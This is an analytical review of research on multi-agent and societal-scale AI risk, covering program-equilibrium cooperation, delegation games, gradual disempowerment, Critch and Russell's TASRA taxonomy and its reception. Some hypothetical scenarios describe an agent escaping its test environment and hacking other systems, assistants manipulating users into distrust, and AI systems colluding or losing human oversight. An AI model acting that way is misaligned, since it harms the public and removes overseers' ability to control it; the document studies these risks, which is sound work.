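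This result gives Kosoy's argument some support. Two programs can cooperate in a single encounter, with no court to enforce a deal, and DUPOC never cooperates with a program that is going to defect. The result also has a probabilistic version, in which each program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other will cooperate with at least that probability. If q is 0.9, both cooperate in the same encounter at least 80% of the time.

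However, the result also shows that owners with good intentions might choose CUPOD because they want a trusting machine, and get mutual defection. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to adopt policies like DUPOC's before they reveal how they work. They also sketch a "cooperative affidavit", a signed statement in which two institutions that have inspected each other predict that they will both cooperate. The affidavit contains no penalties and works only if each institution already has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will.

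DUPOC cooperates only with programs whose behavior it can verify, but the companies in the production web follow goals hidden in large networks of parameters. It also tries every text in order, which would take far too long, so a practical version would need a better search, which Critch and colleagues left as an open problem. The programs have only two options, and "cooperate" has a fixed meaning, whereas real companies and states must first choose among many possible deals, some of which favor one side.

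### Measuring control and cooperation separately

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood model the problem more generally in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024). Each person hands all decisions to their own machine, and the machines interact. The model measures control by how closely each machine's preferences match its user's and how well the machine pursues its own preferences. It measures cooperation by how similar the machines' preferences are to one another and how well the machines work together despite their differences.

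In their opening example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a coastal road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces its value to each of them by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coastal road. Suppose the passengers value the routes exactly as their cars do. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars tossed a coin for the motorway and the loser took the coastal road, each passenger would get 4 on average.

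Sourbut and colleagues proved that even with perfect control of every machine, the users can lose almost the whole range of possible welfare. Suppose each board instead gets 99 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 100 and its partner gets 0. Two machines that perfectly serve their own boards will both defect, so each board gets 1 when it could have had 99. In another family of games, nearly all the welfare is lost even though the machines' preferences become almost identical as the number of available actions grows.

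Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each and varied one of the four measures at a time. Users did better when any measure rose. Alignment mattered more than ability in games this small, where coordination is easy.

The model shows that control does not guarantee cooperation, which settles the logical part of the crux. But Christiano and Kosoy were predicting what capable, aligned machines would do. Such machines might use promises, communication or new institutions to avoid the trap, which the model would count as a greater ability to cooperate. The theorems do not establish how much better machines would become at cooperating as they improved. Sourbut and colleagues do not cite Critch, although their model formalizes the case he had been describing.

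### Losing influence gradually, and evidence on a smaller scale

Shulman and Christiano had assumed that governments and shareholders would keep enough power to protect themselves. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues gave reasons to doubt this. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems need their work and participation. As AI replaces human labor and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and a loss in one area can speed up losses in the others. For instance, companies with more economic power can use it in politics to weaken the rules that restrain them.

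This extends Critch's argument beyond companies and gives a reason why owners might be unable to take back control. Kulveit and colleagues, including Critch's former co-author Krueger, cite Critch's work from 2020, 2023 and 2024, but not the 2021 post. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises an objection to their account similar to the one about efficient companies. It criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. If mass unemployment or political conflict delayed AI development, people might have time to respond.

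In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure: AI systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate, systems with different goals may come into conflict, and systems that should compete may collude. They cite the stories in Critch's 2020 report with Krueger and his 2023 paper with Russell as illuminating, but set out to give more concrete examples "at a more modest scale".

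Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. In their experiment, the two sets of rules required drivers to pull over to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Both trained models had the same goal, so this was purely a failure to coordinate. The researchers expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating.

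They are less optimistic about conflict and collusion, which could get worse as AI systems become more capable. Machines that can make binding promises can also make binding threats, like those in Critch's story of accidental war. Kosoy's hope that capable AIs would learn to cooperate therefore depends partly on how else they learn to use the same abilities.

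## 2023–2026: the TASRA taxonomy of societal-scale risks and its reception

In June 2023, Critch and Russell published *TASRA: A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI*, which is meant to classify every way that AI could harm a society, including the production web. They count harm as societal-scale if it damages a whole society or a system such as global finance, or if it is widespread enough among individuals or groups.

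A few weeks earlier, leading AI scientists and executives had signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yoshua Bengio then called for more concrete accounts of how such harm could happen. The post announcing Critch and Russell's paper presents it partly as a response to that call. Most earlier research on catastrophic risk had focused on a single advanced system with the wrong goals. Critch and Russell also wanted to cover harm from many systems interacting and from people misusing systems that work as designed.

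### Five questions and six types

Their method comes from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers have used since the 1960s. The engineer starts with the failure to be avoided and divides it into cases by asking questions. If the possible answers to each question cover every situation, the final branches do too.

Covering every risk isn't enough to make a classification useful. Critch and Russell point out that sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover them all, but wouldn't help anyone. They chose questions about accountability because the answers suggest where to look for new risks and whom to regulate.

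| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Go to 2 |
| 2. Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Go to 3 |
| 3. Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | Go to 4 |
| 4. Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference | Go to 5 |
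| 5. Are they primarily acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponization | Type 6: state weaponization |

### Harm with no single creator to blame

The paper's real-world example of Type 1 is the 2010 flash crash, which erased more than $1 trillion in US stock market value within minutes. People reversed the damage afterward, but Critch and Russell warn that this may not always be possible.

TASRA also includes a story about slower harm. Employers use a public algorithm to predict whether job applicants are likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm, which directs them toward the unemployed, so they arrest more unemployed people. The algorithm then finds reports of the arrests spreading on social media and rates the same people as even more likely to be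 arrested. Courts struggle to ban the algorithm because it relies on data that anyone can see or buy.

The main remedy is a regulator for algorithms modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage people's mental health, but nobody can notice the effect of one meal, so consumers depend on an agency to test products. Critch and Russell think algorithms can do similar damage. They suggest that heavy use of computing power could trigger oversight, and cite a proposal to the US Senate that companies report any cluster of more than 1,000 AI chips.

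Checking one company at a time would not be enough, because every firm involved in a flash crash might pass its own check. Critch and Russell therefore also call for one or more institutions to observe how computing systems interact worldwide and assess whether humanity could still shut them down or redirect them. They leave open whether this should be a government agency, an international organization, a professional standards body or the public at large. They also expect this oversight to need a new discipline that combines control theory, economics, law and other fields, so the remedy for the type of risk that most distinguishes their taxonomy is the furthest from being ready to use.

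### Creators who misjudge the harm or accept it

For Type 2, Critch and Russell imagine a chatbot that advises people about stress. It does well in a six-month trial, so its makers release it for free, and more than half of people in their twenties become regular users. The bot often tells them to distance themselves from the source of their stress. Users in the trial rarely knew one another, but after the release whole groups of friends receive the same advice, take it more seriously and leave their jobs or colleges together.

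As a remedy, Critch and Russell propose "scope sensitivity", meaning that a system should behave more cautiously as the number of its copies grows. A bot that persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park gives that person a pleasant walk, but a million copies doing the same would make the park unbearably crowded. Each copy would need at least a rough estimate of how many others are running. Critch and Russell also discuss systems that predict their own impact and avoid affecting areas outside their task, but in 2023 researchers had barely tried such methods outside the laboratory.

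In the Type 3 story, a company offers an assistant that drafts emails and privately explains its suggestions. The assistant learns from how often users send its drafts, and they send more when its explanations make them nervous about offending someone. It therefore learns to encourage secrecy and worry. Years pass before anyone notices that people have come to distrust one another. The makers should have measured benefit rather than use, for example by asking users how they felt about their email.

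Critch and Russell consider the assistance game a partial remedy. A system trying to learn what its user wants has a reason not to deceive the user, because deception would spoil the evidence it learns from. But the game can still go wrong if designers specify it badly, and its simplest form does not deal with technology that changes what people want. Protecting society also requires a game with at least four players: the system, its creators, its users and everyone else.

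Type 4 covers harm that creators foresee and allow as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. In the paper's story, a company automatically tests changes to its product and keeps those that attract more users. The system ends up attracting users by making them cause problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees object, and one arranges an outside audit. The auditors cannot understand the system well enough to prove anything, and no law requires the company to make it understandable, so the harm continues. Critch and Russell want regular examinations of how such products affect people, and AI systems that auditors can interpret.

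### Weapons made by criminals and states

Type 5 includes technology built for terrorism. Critch and Russell also discuss harmless technology that criminals adapt, such as delivery-drone software repurposed to carry explosives. Their main remedy is to make programs hard to alter.

Suppose a developer wants to release software that describes pictures but refuses to describe people. Training it only on pictures without people may not work, because it could generalize to people anyway. The developer could instead add a second program that checks each picture for people first. A hacker might remove the check, so the developer scrambles the combined program so that it behaves the same but nobody can separate its parts. Cryptographers have developed a theoretical basis for this, called indistinguishability obfuscation, but in 2023 it was still too inefficient for practical use.

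The same protection might stop a state with no strong AI laboratory, but not one that can build its own weapons. For Type 6, Critch and Russell therefore look for ways to give states less reason to fight, including AI mediators and shared control of powerful systems.

Critch and Russell propose a game as a first research step toward such a mediator. Bob controls a video game but does not know its goal, while Alice, who is far away, knows the goal but has no controller. Alice incurs a penalty for writing to Bob herself, but not for choosing a message suggested by an AI assistant. The assistant succeeds if it helps Bob score well without taking much of Alice's attention. In a later version, both people would have goals of their own, and the assistant could propose contracts between them. A mediator would face the familiar trade-off between making deals appealing and making them fair. Critch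 and Russell call the use of AI to prevent war a long shot that is worth exploring because the benefit would be so large.

### Does every case land in the right place?

Every question has a yes-or-no answer, so every case falls under some type. But the answers depend on how one interprets words such as "primarily" and "substantial", and on what one counts as the technology. In the flash crash, for example, each algorithm had an identifiable maker. If the technology is one firm's algorithm, the answer to the first question is yes, and the crash probably belongs under Type 2, because the firm did not expect to affect society. The crash belongs under Type 1 only if the technology is all the algorithms together.

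Working through the questions reveals two larger problems, neither taken from a published critic. One is that the questions concern a technology's creators, but someone else may cause the harm. Suppose a company releases a chatbot that it expects to be important and safe, and a criminal uses it to write software that shuts down hospitals. The company is a unified creator that expected a major impact but not a substantial risk, so the case falls under Type 3. If the company had foreseen the danger, the case would fall under Type 4. Neither version falls under Type 5, where the paper discusses the misuse of well-meant technology.

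Critch and Russell could reply that a criminal who modifies a system becomes the creator of a new one, which is true of the drone with explosives but not of someone who types requests into an unmodified chatbot. Their diagram also lists the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under Type 2. The same problem arises with states, because the diagram describes Type 6 as AI that states deploy, while the question leading to Type 6 is about who created the AI. A second set of questions about the users would fix this.

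The other problem concerns careful developers. Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes the test environment and hacks other systems, harming a whole society. The company is a unified creator that expects its models to have a major impact. If its leaders signed the 2023 extinction statement, they can hardly say that they foresaw no substantial risk. They did not intend any harm, so the case falls under "willful indifference", the same category as the company that ignored its own employees.

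The label may not fit a company that had tried to isolate the agent and stopped all work on it as soon as anyone noticed the escape. Its precautions may have been inadequate, but stopping work is not indifference. A developer that had never considered the danger would receive the milder label "worse than expected", so the taxonomy makes developers look worse for thinking ahead. Dividing Type 4 by whether the creators took reasonable precautions would fix this and still cover every case.

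### What others made of the taxonomy

On the AI Alignment Forum, the post announcing Critch and Russell's paper received a score of 30 and no comments, whereas Critch's 2021 post had started a long argument. The announcement directed readers to Twitter for discussion and acknowledged that many of the ideas would not be new to the forum. Critch hoped the paper would persuade a wider audience that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to find risks.

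The clearest later use of *TASRA* is in a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications. They used *TASRA* as one of four key papers to check whether their machine-assisted search was finding relevant work. *TASRA* is not among the 20 most cited classifications in the collection; the least cited of those 20 had 122 citations in November 2025.

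The database sorts risks by cause and by kind of harm. Slattery and colleagues based their classification of causes on a taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which they chose because it was simple and widely cited. Critch and Russell had criticized that taxonomy for assuming that a system's creators all share one intention. Slattery and colleagues revised it and added an "other" category for risks that arise from human–AI interaction or have no clear cause. They put about a fifth of the risks they coded in that category, but none from *TASRA*. They attributed each of its coded risks to either humans or AI, which loses the main point of Type 1.

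Slattery and colleagues also distinguish 24 kinds of harm, and they placed *TASRA*'s risks under four: weapons and mass harm, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness. They did not place any under their separate category for risks from several interacting AI systems, even though the flash crash and the production web both involve such interactions. Only 7% of the classifications are in that category. The omission reflects how the coders read each text more than what Critch and Russell wrote, but anyone who searches the database for multi-agent risks will not find their paper.

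Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside released a better-known classification in the same month, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which had 225 citations by November 2025. It has four categories: malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. They may not cover every case, and one disaster could belong to several, because they don't come from a chain of questions as *TASRA*'s types do. But a criminal's misuse of a well-meant chatbot clearly belongs under malicious use, whoever built the chatbot. A system that pursues its own goals belongs under rogue AIs, whereas in *TASRA* it could fall under several types depending on what its makers expected. *TASRA* better classifies harm that ordinary companies cause together without a race, an accident or a rogue machine. Slattery and colleagues did not code either work under multi-agent risks.

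### Who answers for many agents at once?

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to judge how serious such risks are and who should deal with them, in three rounds from September to November 2025. In the later rounds, participants saw the others' anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. The study used the 24 categories from the MIT database and does not cite *TASRA*, so it is evidence about the concern behind Type 1, not about *TASRA*'s influence.

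For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave every risk, including those from interacting AI systems, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

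That minimum is weak evidence about multi-agent risks in particular, because it also applies to the mistreatment of AI systems, which many experts found hard to rate because the scale did not count harm to AI. A financial loss of $100 billion is also far more likely than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not trained forecasters and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

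In the written comments, one expert feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents while depending on them too heavily to "just turn it off", a scenario close to the production web. Another thought that interactions between agents mostly make other risks worse, and that better transparency and controls on each system could reduce the danger. If the second expert is right, Type 1 risks require fewer new measures than Critch and Russell proposed.

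The experts mostly agreed about who was responsible. For nearly every risk, they assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and they rated users and the public as the most vulnerable. They agreed less about the companies that supply computing power and networks. One expert wanted to hold these companies responsible for multi-agent risks because agents communicate through their services, and the companies could require each agent to prove its identity.

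Saeri and colleagues regard this as a dispute about values that more data will not settle, since it depends on how much blame belongs to those who are only indirectly involved. They warn of an "accountability sink", in which many parties share responsibility and none acts on it. They recommend that developers and public authorities keep primary responsibility, with others providing additional protection. For Type 1, this means assigning responsibility before anyone knows which combination of systems will cause the harm.

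Some of the oversight that Critch and Russell wanted now exists in the European Union. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers resemble those of the regulator for algorithms that Critch and Russell wanted, though they cover only one class of AI. The Act also exempts research and testing by developers before they put a model on the market, so the Commission could lack authority to act if a model escaped during a company's own tests.

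These powers work best against harm that investigators can trace to one provider. If agents from ten companies brought down a market together, each company's model might have passed its evaluation, and it would be unclear whom to fine. Critch and Russell proposed worldwide oversight for such cases, but it does not yet exist. Most current legislation works within countries, as Saeri and colleagues point out, although risks such as cyberattacks and races between developers cross borders and may need international coordination.
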